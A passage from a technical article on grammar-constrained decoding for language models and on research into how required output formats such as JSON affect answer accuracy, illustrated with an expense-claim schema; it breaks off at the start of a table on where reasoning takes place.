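with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. For example, the model has reached the `decision` field for the wine, where the schema allows only `count`, `exclude` and `cannot_decide`. The probabilities here are invented:

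| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| reject | 0.50 | 0 |
| exclude | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| count | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| cannot | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The mask removes "reject", and the probabilities of the other three values double. This helps here because `exclude` is the schema's word for the same decision. The mask doesn't make `count` less likely relative to `exclude`, since both are valid.

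*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) assigns the second step to an incremental parser, which takes the grammar and the unfinished text and returns the tokens that may follow. It also notes that the method needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each decoding step, which services such as OpenAI's didn't reveal. Developers who used commercial models therefore had to wait for the providers to add constrained decoding.

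### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

The second step is harder than it sounds, because the model's tokens don't match the grammar's symbols. In the expense record, the grammar treats the closing quotation mark of a string, the comma after it and the opening quotation mark of the next field name as separate symbols, but the model's vocabulary may well have one token for all three. The engine can allow this token only if the string may end here, a comma may follow and another field may come after that. A token can also end in the middle of a symbol. After "79", for example, the number may be complete or the model may still add ".50".

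The engine has to know, for each token in the vocabulary and each possible state, which sequences of grammar symbols the token could be part of. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, reduce this work by precomputing only the sequences that the model's tokens can produce. Their tool is about 800 lines of Python. They found that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs, and they argue that such a simple program is easier to test.

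*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) proves that the parser stacks that can accept a given token form a regular language, so a finite automaton can recognise them. The engine can then use the automaton to look up a ready-made mask instead of testing tokens one by one. In tests on three programming languages and JSON, generation was almost as fast as without constraints.

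A mask can also push the model into a sequence of tokens that it would rarely write. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" as the answer to a mathematics problem. A JSON number can't contain a comma, so the engine blocks it. The model should continue with "000", but the unusual position may lead it to write "890000" instead, which makes a valid record with an answer ten times too large.

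### How masking changes the model's choices

Even a perfect engine distorts the model's output probabilities, because it checks only whether a valid ending is possible, not how likely the model is to reach one. Suppose an unconstrained model starts its output with A 80% of the time and with B 20% of the time, and the full output has a 5% chance of satisfying the schema after A and a 100% chance after B.

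| First token | Model's probability | Valid continuations | Probability of this start and a valid ending | Share of valid outputs | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 5% | 0.04 | 17% | 80% |
| B | 0.20 | 100% | 0.20 | 83% | 20% |

Without masking, the model has a 24% chance of writing a valid output and a 4% chance of writing a valid output that starts with A. If it wrote freely and only the valid outputs were kept, 17% of them would start with A. Under masking, 80% do, because the mask allows both tokens at the start and so leaves their probabilities unchanged. After A, the mask forces the model into one of the few valid continuations, however improbable they are.

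With the expense schema, for example, the model might begin the `rule` field for the wine with "no", as the start of "no alcohol". The engine allows this because `no_rule_fits` is a permitted value, but it then forces the model to complete that value. The record now says that no rule applies to the wine, although the model would have cited the right rule in the wrong words.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a clearer example, adapted from an earlier paper. A model writes five binary digits, with every sequence equally likely. The grammar allows 00000 or any sequence that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid sequences, so each should come up one time in 17. Under masking, the model starts with 0 half the time and can then only produce 00000, so that sequence makes up half of all outputs.

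Retrying avoids this problem. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that drawing outputs and discarding the invalid ones is a standard statistical method called rejection sampling. It preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, as long as each attempt starts afresh from the same prompt. But it wastes attempts. In the example with A and B, getting one valid output takes about four attempts on average, and a long record under a strict schema could take far more.

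### Grammar-aligned decoding

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to get the right proportions with less waste. Their method uses expected future grammaticality, the probability that the model will end up with a valid output if it writes freely from a given point. If *c*(*t*) is this probability after adding token *t*, the correct weight for the token is *p*(*t*) × *c*(*t*). In the example, *c* is 0.05 for A and 1 for B, so the weights are 0.04 and 0.20, and A gets its correct share of 17%. Ordinary masking uses a weight of *p*(*t*) for every allowed token, as if *c* were always 1.

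Computing *c* exactly would mean following every possible continuation, so the algorithm, called ASAp, estimates it instead. It starts by assuming that *c* is 1 for every allowed token, which makes the first output the same as under masking. As it generates, it records how much probability fell on invalid tokens and lowers its estimates accordingly, then samples again. A single output that starts with A is enough to correct the estimate from 1 to 0.05 if the invalid continuations after A all show up at the very next token, but it takes many more if they show up much later.

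ASAp's main weakness is that it has to discover each error before it can rule it out. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that it works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but is about as slow as rejection sampling when there are many possible errors. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes two alternatives that also converge on the right proportions. Sequential Monte Carlo develops a group of partial outputs in parallel and regularly resamples them, which suits graphics processors but needs more memory. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a complete output and keeps revising it.

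In tests on code generation and language tasks, Park and colleagues found that ASAp's outputs were often more probable under the model than those from ordinary masking. More probable outputs aren't necessarily more accurate, though, and masking can distort the model's choice without making it worse, because it may remove more wrong answers than right ones. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute more of the accuracy loss in their tests to asking for a format than to masking. For an ordinary contract, avoiding traps like the "no" in `no_rule_fits`, or letting the model draft its answer before the constraint applies, is probably more useful than running a sampling algorithm many times per record.

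### What grammar engines can handle

JSON Schema has many features, and an engine may support only some of them. Geng and colleagues built *JSONSchemaBench* to find out how much this matters. It contains 9,558 schemas in ten collections, including function calls, settings for server software, a newspaper's content system and thousands of files from GitHub. They tested four open-source engines and the services of OpenAI and Google.

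For each collection, they measured the share of schemas that an engine accepted and the share for which it went on to produce valid output. These are the figures for three of the collections, with the accepted share first:

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100% / 90% | 100% / 65% | 100% / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 90% / 86% | 60% / 41% |
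| Llamacpp | 98% / 95% | 85% / 75% | 61% / 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 91% / 79% | 69% / 28% |
| Outlines | 99% / 95% | 86% / 59% | 47% / 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 30% / 29% | 9% / 9% |
| Gemini | 86% / 86% | 8% / 7% | under 1% accepted |

The commercial services rejected most of the harder schemas, but their output nearly always matched the ones they accepted. The open-source engines accepted many more and failed on some of them. Geng and colleagues counted invalid records as failures, along with any schema that took more than 40 seconds to compile or whose output took more than 40 seconds to generate. These time limits explain most of Outlines' low scores. The open-source engines ran with a model of only one billion parameters, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of OpenAI and Google.

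A second test used the official JSON Schema test suite, whose 45 categories include both valid and invalid data. The suite can show whether an engine is over-constrained, meaning it blocks data that the schema allows, or under-constrained, meaning it accepts data that the schema forbids. Over-constraint may keep the model from giving the right answer. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories but was under-constrained in 38, while Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 and was under-constrained in 1. Guidance's pattern is safer for a contract because a developer sees a compile error during testing, while a missing constraint may go unnoticed until an invalid record arrives.

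Constrained decoding can be faster than unconstrained decoding. With an eight-billion-parameter model, generation took about 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without constraints, 27 to 30 with Llamacpp, 30 to 47 with Outlines and 6 to 9 with Guidance. Guidance saves time by skipping the model when the schema leaves just one possible continuation. Once a record has reached the end of the `items` list, for example, the engine can write `"eligible_total":` without calling the model. Outlines also needed several seconds to compile a schema, while the other two took less than a tenth of a second. XGrammar ran on different software, where it was slower per token than Guidance.

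These results are from early 2025, and both the engines and the commercial services have changed since, so a developer should test the current version with the actual schema, including some records that the schema should reject.

### Training a model to follow schemas

Training makes valid output more likely without changing the decoding process. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning because they couldn't produce enough valid records for their complex schemas to train the model on schemas paired with matching records. The model writes several outputs for each schema, and training makes an output more likely if it scores higher than the average of the others.

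The validator scores the share of tokens that are correct, because a pass-or-fail score would give an output with one missing comma the same zero as nonsense. If the JSON doesn't parse, the validator splits the text at the error and checks the rest. The model also learns to write short comments about the structure before each field, and the validator ignores these comments.

| Model | Before training | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
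|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 36.45% | 60.59% | 79.67% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 28.51% | 56.48% | 72.50% |

Both models scored higher overall than GPT-4o, which got 61.06% on the same test. In a shorter training run with the smaller model, a pass-or-fail score raised the result from 28.51% to only 31.15%. Adding the comments brought it to 44.89%, and adding the detailed score brought it to 35.59%. The comments, which plan the structure in words, seem to have helped more than the detailed score.

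The effect on other abilities was mixed. The larger model's score on school mathematics in JSON fell from 95.91% to 90.90% after reinforcement learning, while its score on a harder set rose slightly, from 85.60% to 88.00%. Training on examples cut its score on the harder set to 63.80%. On a test of function calls, reinforcement learning worked better than training on examples for the larger model, but worse for the smaller one.

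A fifth of the larger model's outputs still failed, so training can't replace constrained decoding, but it can complement it. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a model to suit a particular grammar, without example answers, so that the mask has less to correct. Training rewards an output for being likely given the input and for making the input easy to reconstruct from it, both calculated with a frozen reference model. Each reward alone led to a different kind of useless output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this training improved constrained decoding by 9.8 points on average, without adding computation at inference.

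### What providers guarantee

OpenAI has offered constrained decoding for schemas since August 2024. It warns that in its older JSON mode, the model may write whitespace until it reaches the token limit if the prompt doesn't mention JSON. A mask that only blocks invalid JSON doesn't prevent this, because whitespace is always valid between the parts of a JSON object.

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a public beta for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, announced in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*. By October 2026, the feature had left beta and covered Anthropic's newer models.

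OpenAI and Anthropic now promise output that matches the schema, with exceptions. The table compares OpenAI's documentation as of August 2026 with Anthropic's as of October 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal for safety reasons | Output may not match the schema | Output may not match the schema |
| Token limit reached | Output may be incomplete | Output may be incomplete |
| Limits on numbers, such as `maximum` | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | Not supported |
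| Limits on the length of a list | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Supported | Not supported |
| Optional fields | Not allowed; a field can be null instead | Up to 24 per request |
| Limits on size | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting | 16 fields with alternative types, 180 seconds to compile |
| Capital letters in closed lists | No exception listed | May differ from the schema |

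The expense schema stays within both sets of limits. Six of its fields can hold a value or null, which count towards Anthropic's limit of 16, and every field is marked as required. Requiring every field also preserves their order, because Anthropic's service writes all required fields before the optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If a developer made `assumption` optional, the model would write it only after `decision`.

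One of Anthropic's exceptions is a particular problem for contracts with reasoning fields. A field for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal, and the company recommends using a field for a short explanation instead. A field name like the one Le tested, which was an instruction to show all intermediate steps, could cause such a refusal. Fields for a quotation, a rule and an assumption are less likely to, because they are for evidence rather than a train of thought.

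Refusals are easy to miss because Anthropic's service returns them with the same network status as a successful response, and only a separate stop reason distinguishes them. Repairing an output cut off at the token limit is also risky. If `"payment": 75` is cut off after the 7, adding the missing bracket makes the record valid, and the employee gets 7 euros instead of 75. The program should therefore check the stop reason before parsing the output and reject incomplete outputs.

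## What a required format does to answer accuracy

A contract is a poor choice if it makes the model get more answers wrong. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether this happens. The format tax is a model's accuracy with free-form output minus its accuracy with a required format on the same problems. A tax of five percentage points means that the model gets five fewer answers right per hundred problems when the format is required, and a negative tax means that the format improves accuracy.

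Reported effects of a required format on accuracy range from a loss of more than 60 points to a gain of 87. Much of this range depends on how researchers score a right answer in the wrong format. Strict scoring counts it as wrong because a program that expects a valid record can't use it, while lenient scoring counts it as right because the model solved the problem.

### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the argument about how required formats affect accuracy with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, a paper in the industry track of the EMNLP conference. They tested five models on four classification tasks and three reasoning tasks: GSM8K math problems, a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. The models answered in ordinary text, in a format described in the prompt (JSON, XML or YAML), or in JSON mode.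 Because small changes in wording can affect scores, they averaged results over several versions of each prompt.

Reasoning scores mostly fell, and they concluded that stricter formats generally do more harm. These are their results on GSM8K for four of the models:

| Model | Text | JSON, fields not specified | JSON, fields specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
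| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Only Llama's accuracy fell much when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields. Specifying them lowered accuracy far more, though some of that drop may have little to do with reasoning. On GSM8K, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON outputs and 23% of Llama's failed to parse, which could explain much of their losses. Parsing failures can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss, because nearly all of its outputs parsed. Tam and colleagues also point to Llama's results on Last Letter, where almost every JSON output parsed but accuracy was 38 points lower than with text.

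Another cause of lower accuracy is the order of the fields. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. Enforcing a schema with the reasoning field before the answer field would have prevented this.

On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode often matched or beat text, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was much better with it at choosing the right diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by narrowing the possible answers.

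With OpenAI's Structured Outputs, which was new at the time, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in text and 87.0% in JSON mode. On Last Letter, it scored 86.1% with Structured Outputs, 83.1% in text and 76.0% in JSON mode. Structured Outputs also beat JSON mode on the shuffled objects task. Because Structured Outputs is stricter than JSON mode, these results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that stricter formats do more harm.

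Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, the company that makes the Outlines engine and has a commercial interest in the question. He found that one of the JSON-mode prompts for Llama included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. The text prompt described the expected format in full, so comparing results from the two prompts reveals little about the effect of JSON itself.

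Kurt also objected to the scoring. Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers, and called this a "perfect text parser". Kurt took one set of their recorded Llama outputs and extracted the answers in three ways. Accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a looser pattern that also matched answers such as "e-S-S-E". The extraction method alone therefore changed the score by up to 26 points.

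He then reran Llama-3-8B with a prompt that described the JSON and included a worked example. Enforcing the structure raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on the shuffled objects.

Kurt concludes that structured generation clearly doesn't hurt accuracy, but the gains he measured are small. The four-point gain on Last Letter amounts to six questions out of 150. His schema for that task also allowed only answers of four capital letters, which ruled out many wrong answers. The re-run is good evidence that poor prompts caused much of Llama's sharp drop in accuracy, but weak evidence that a format improves reasoning.

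### A causal analysis of GPT-4o

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used better-matched prompts in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They converted one prompt template into text, JSON, XML and YAML versions, each asking for reasoning and an answer, and combined each version with several wordings of the instructions. They ran GPT-4o on eight datasets, including GSM8K, Last Letter and questions about credit risk and program code. They then used statistical tests to determine whether the format, the instructions or both had changed accuracy.

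Yuan and colleagues found that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. They count 48 because eight datasets and three formats make 24 comparisons, and they judged each at two thresholds of statistical significance, 5% and 10%.

The format made a statistically significant difference at the 5% level in two of the 24 comparisons. JSON lowered accuracy on the shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised it on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%. About one such result would be expected by chance even if format had no effect. YAML also lowered accuracy on program code from 83.1% to 79.1%, but this was significant only at the 10% level.

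"No effect" means only that the tests didn't detect one. On questions about running computer systems, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, and this still counted as no effect. Some of the tasks may also have been too easy to reveal a loss, since GPT-4o scored 94% or more on three of them in plain text. Yuan and colleagues do show that a strong model using a simple two-field record loses little or no accuracy on ordinary tasks. Losses could still be large for weaker models, harder tasks or longer records.

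### How much comes from the prompt and how much from the decoder

Both the prompt instructions for a format and the constrained decoding that enforces it can reduce accuracy. In an April 2026 preprint, Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by running the same prompts with and without constrained decoding.

The tests covered six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The schemas were short, with one field for reasoning followed by one for the answer. Scoring was lenient, and for the mathematics problems a judge model checked whether each answer matched the reference. An automatic extractor had missed correct answers in unusual markup, which inflated the average loss of accuracy in mathematics from 6.6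 points to 10.1.

Averaged over the open-weight models, tasks and formats, the results were:

| Condition | Valid outputs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for the format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Prompt asks, decoder enforces | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a question-by-question test. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format they compared, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared even when the prompt asked for the format but nothing enforced it.

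The averages hide large effects of the mask on some models. For JSON on the mathematics problems, masking increased the loss from 11.9 to 22.8 points for SmolLM3-3B, from 9.1 to 15.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.8 to 12.7 for Qwen3-32B. It made almost no difference for two of the other open-weight models. A developer using a small open-weight model for calculations should test the mask separately instead of relying on the average.

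The newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points on the logic puzzles in JSON, apparently because the template led it to work through the clues more reliably.

The same model was also harmed most by a mask. When the decoder enforced XML on the mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON caused no such problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured output covered JSON and didn't carry over to other formats.

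Merely asking for JSON can make a model reason worse, possibly because the request cuts the reasoning short or diverts it. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-form ones. Right answers turned into wrong ones least often when the length hardly changed, and more than 40% of the time when it changed most, in either direction. The pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a model that is unsure how to solve a problem may vary in both length and answer.

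A required format can also lower the quality of answers to problems that have no single right answer. Lee and colleagues had models write essays and other prose in LaTeX, and a judge model rated most of the results lower than free-form versions. Stripping the markup before judging hardly changed the ratings, so the writing itself was worse.

### Long schemas and models near their limits

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the format tax depends on how much ability a model has to spare. The study is a single-author preprint from June 2026, and most of its results come from samples of 100 problems. Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and requested the formats in the prompt without using constrained decoding to enforce a schema.

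Fan's main schema is much longer than the others in this dispute. It has seven top-level fields, several of them nested, and requires a restatement of the problem, an estimate of its difficulty, the unit and role of every known value, a sanity check for every step and an alternative way to verify the result. A long prompt could lower accuracy regardless of format, so Fan wrote a control prompt for the same analysis in ordinary prose. The table gives averages over three runs on 100 of the hardest problems from a competition mathematics set.

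| Model | Short free-form prompt | Full analysis in prose | Full analysis in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra analysis lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points for Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and writing that analysis as JSON lowered accuracy by another 19 to 28 points. XML had about as large an effect as JSON. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four models, no format made a significant difference.

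Fan then varied the size of the schema, again on the hard problems:

| Model | Free-form | Answer only | Reasoning, answer | Approach, steps, answer | Seven fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

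A record with one field for reasoning and one for the answer lowered accuracy little or not at all, even for the weakest model. The seven-field record lowered it a lot for three of the four models. GPT-4o's 17% result with an answer-only record has a different cause, since the model had nowhere to write its reasoning.

The figure for Sonnet with seven fields is doubtful. When Fan repeated that test later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other results stayed the same. Fan thinks the provider altered its service, and keeps the original figure. That may be right, but an unexplained change of 30 points is as large as the effects the study reports, and it undermines the claim that a strong model can follow a long schema without losing accuracy.

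Haiku lost accuracy because it often ran out of tokens. The models could write at most 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's seven-field records hit that limit. The final answer was the last field, so a cut-off record usually didn't contain it. The scoring program then took the last number in the text as the answer, which is why the study reports no parsing failures. Nearly all of these cut-off responses were wrong.

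Haiku's accuracy rose to 81.7% with a higher limit of 4,096 tokens and to 84.0% with 8,192. Both scores are above its 80.7% with the prose control, so most of the loss that seemed specific to JSON came from the token limit. Sonnet avoided this loss because its responses are much shorter. On the problems that both models solved in free text, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, never hit the limit, and quadrupling its allowance only raised its score from 34% to 36%. Fan proposes that keeping track of brackets, field names and types competes with the reasoning when a model is already near the limit of its ability. Across models and benchmarks, the accuracy loss did tend to be larger where a model was weaker on other hard tasks, but the experiments provide no direct evidence of this competition. A seven-field schema also breaks the derivation into small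 entries and asks for material unrelated to the answer, and either could disrupt a weak model.

The effect also depends on the task. On multiple-choice questions, a JSON record with an analysis of each option raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points in law and lowered it by 13 in physics. Fan suggests that going through the options one by one suits legal questions, while physics needs an unbroken derivation.

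Fan also claims that a required format makes even the strongest models less accurate. On 133 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), so the claim needs a larger test.

**Forced function calls.** Some services let a developer require the model to respond by calling a function, which means filling in the function's arguments. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard problems in free text, 51% in JSON mode and 10% with a forced function call. In the forced calls, it wrote the arguments without reasoning first, and its responses were less than half as long as in free text. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so on 8 of 100 problems and solved 57% overall. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell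 sharply with an answer-only record. In both cases, the lack of room for reasoning is a better explanation than JSON syntax.

Another test prompted the models to solve the problem in prose before writing the JSON. Compared with filling in the seven fields directly, this raised accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0% for Haiku, from 37.4% to 56.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 42.0% to 58.3% for GPT-4o. Fan counts this as evidence that reasoning and formatting compete.

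But the delayed prompt asked for a record with only three fields. Haiku reached 86.0% with a three-field schema and no delay, so the shorter record could explain its entire recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1% with three fields and no delay, so the delay may have contributed the remaining ten points or so of its recovery.

### Why two studies disagree about Claude Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found no format tax for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Fan found one of 36 points. Both used JSON and competition mathematics.

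| Study | Fields | Token limit | Problems | Free-form | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2 | 8,192 | 500 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Fan | 7 | 2,048 | 100 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| Fan, higher limit | 7 | 8,192 | 100 | 88.7% | 84.0% |

With the same token limit as Lee and colleagues, the accuracy loss in Fan's study shrinks to 4.7 points. With a two-field schema the loss disappears, and Haiku scored 90.3% in Fan's test, against 86.0% in free text. The 4.7-point loss with the longer schema could come from the schema's length, the harder problems or chance in a sample of 100. The two studies therefore agree about Haiku when the record is short and the model has enough tokens to finish it. Before attributing a drop in accuracy to JSON, a developer should check how many outputs hit the token limit.

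### A proof that masking doesn't hurt

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026), a preprint that has been submitted for review, goes further and argues that masking can't lower accuracy under the right conditions. It presents both a proof and experiments. The proof concerns the moment when the model has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer.

1. Hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed. Suppose that exactly one string counts as the right answer, and that it consists of *n* tokens. Let *p*₁ be the model's probability for the first of these tokens, *p*₂ its probability for the second token after the first, and so on. Without a mask, the chance of the right answer is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.
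2. Assume that the right answer satisfies the constraint. The mask then never blocks any of its tokens.
3. At each step, let *Z* be the total probability of all the tokens that the mask allows. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by *Z*, so *p*₁ becomes *p*₁ / *Z*₁, and likewise for the other tokens.
4. With the mask, the chance of the right answer is therefore (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ).
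5. A total probability can't exceed 1, so the product of the *Z* values can't either. Dividing by it leaves the chance the same or makes it larger.
6. If the mask removes at least one token that the model might have written on the way to the right answer, one of the *Z* values is below 1, and the chance goes up.

In the expense claim, suppose the model is about to write the payment. Its next token is "75" with probability 0.60, "€" with probability 0.30 (on the way to "€75") and "74" with probability 0.10. The schema requires a number, so the mask blocks "€". The remaining probabilities sum to *Z* = 0.70, and the chance of "75" rises from 60% to 0.60 / 0.70, or about 86%.

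The proof is correct, but it assumes strict scoring. A person reading the outputs would also accept "€75", and would judge the model right 90% of the time before masking and 86% afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues state explicitly that they count a right answer as wrong if a program can't extract it under the constraint, and this includes valid JSON inside the code-block markers that many models add.

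The other two assumptions matter less. Steps 3 to 5 work for any string that satisfies the constraint, so they still work when there are several right answers or when the string is a whole record that includes the reasoning. If the engine isn't over-constrained, masking never makes a valid output less likely, so it can't reduce accuracy when only valid outputs can count as right.

### How both sides can report true numbers

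A hypothetical case shows how much measured accuracy depends on the scoring. A prompt asks for a JSON record, but the model opens with prose 90% of the time, and 90% of those answers are correct. The other 10% of the time it opens with a brace, and only 40% of those answers are correct, perhaps because the model reasons less. Every response that opens with a brace is valid JSON.

| Opening | How often | Right when it opens this way | Share of all outputs that are right |
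|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Brace | 10% | 40% | 4% |

Under lenient scoring, the model's accuracy is 81% plus 4%, or 85%. Under strict scoring it is 4%, because only outputs that open with a brace count. With constrained decoding, every output must open with a brace, so the model's accuracy is 40% under either kind of scoring.

Masking lowers accuracy by 45 points under lenient scoring but raises it by 36 points, from 4% to 40%, under strict scoring. Both results are correct, and the strict one is consistent with the proof. For a developer, the effect of masking depends on whether something else, such as a second model call, can turn the prose into a record. If so, masking loses many correct answers; otherwise, it makes ten times as many answers usable.

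The published results differ in the same way. Lee and colleagues scored leniently and found that masking lowered scores by 1.6 points on average. Nguyen and colleagues scored strictly, used the same prompts with and without the mask, and found that masking matched or beat unconstrained output in every comparison.

In the most dramatic reported result, Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7% when the decoder enforced JSON along with a limit on the answer. Only 0.2% of its unconstrained outputs had parsed. The same model scored 82.9% without enforcement when the prompt let it reason in prose and end with a short JSON answer, so enforcement didn't improve its mathematical ability. By contrast, Qwen3-8B already followed the JSON format on Last Letter, and enforcing the format left its score unchanged at 75.6%.

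A developer can't decide from these comparisons whether to ask for reasoning inside JSON. With the mask on, Llama-3-8B scored 2.0% on Last Letter when it reasoned inside the JSON record and 71.0% when it reasoned in prose and the mask covered only the answer. Qwen3-8B scored higher inside the record (79.6%) than in prose (76.4%). Like Lee and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt, but their own comparison doesn't isolate the prompt's effect because the mask also covers more of the output when the model reasons inside the record.

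In one side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested a mask that contradicted the prompt. The prompt asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. Nguyen and colleagues find this promising for filtering out prohibited words, since the models mostly still conveyed the right label. For contract design, the drop is a reason to use the same words in the prompt and the schema.

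### Limits on the range of the answer

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes the structure of the output, for example by requiring valid JSON but allowing any text in the answer field. A validity constraint rules out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters in that field, since every correct answer on Last Letter has four. A reasoning constraint dictates part of the reasoning.

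Most of the benefit came from the limit on the answer whenever the models already followed the format fairly well. These are the results on Last Letter for four of the models, which reasoned in prose before writing a JSON answer:

| Model | No mask | JSON enforced | JSON and four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
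| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Some of the gains are real corrections. In one example, the model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". With the limit in place, it couldn't stop after three letters and answered "oyaa". Other gains only change the formatting, such as "H E N E" becoming "hene", or "28.00" becoming "28" on GSM8K. Lenient scoring would have accepted the original answers, and the published scores don't show how many gains are of each kind.

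This also helps explain the earlier results. Kurt's schema for Last Letter had the same four-letter limit, and the classification tasks on which Tam and colleagues saw gains have a short list of possible answers. In these cases, the constraint gives the model information about the answer as well as a format, so the improvement doesn't show that writing JSON is harmless.

Constraints on the reasoning are less dependable, because it is hard to know in advance which reasoning will work. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", a phrase that had raised accuracy in earlier research. On problems from the 2026 AIME, three models gained 1 to 2.5 points and a fourth lost 6.6. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the direction of the smaller effects is uncertain.

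A limit on the answer can also conceal an error. Suppose the company enforces a maximum payment of 75.00 during decoding, and the model has wrongly counted the wine and is about to write 101.50. The mask blocks that number, so the model has to write another, such as 75.00 or 10.15. Without the limit, the model would have written 101.50, and a program comparing it with the cap would have sent the claim to a person. Limits work best against slips in writing down an answer the model has already worked out. When an impossible value probably comes from faulty reasoning, it is safer to let the model write it and have a program reject the record afterwards.

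## Choosing where the reasoning takes place

A model can work out the expense claim before or while it writes the record, or not at all. The developer controls this by choosing when the schema starts to apply and whether it includes a field for reasoning. There are five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Procedure | Cost | What an auditor can read | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
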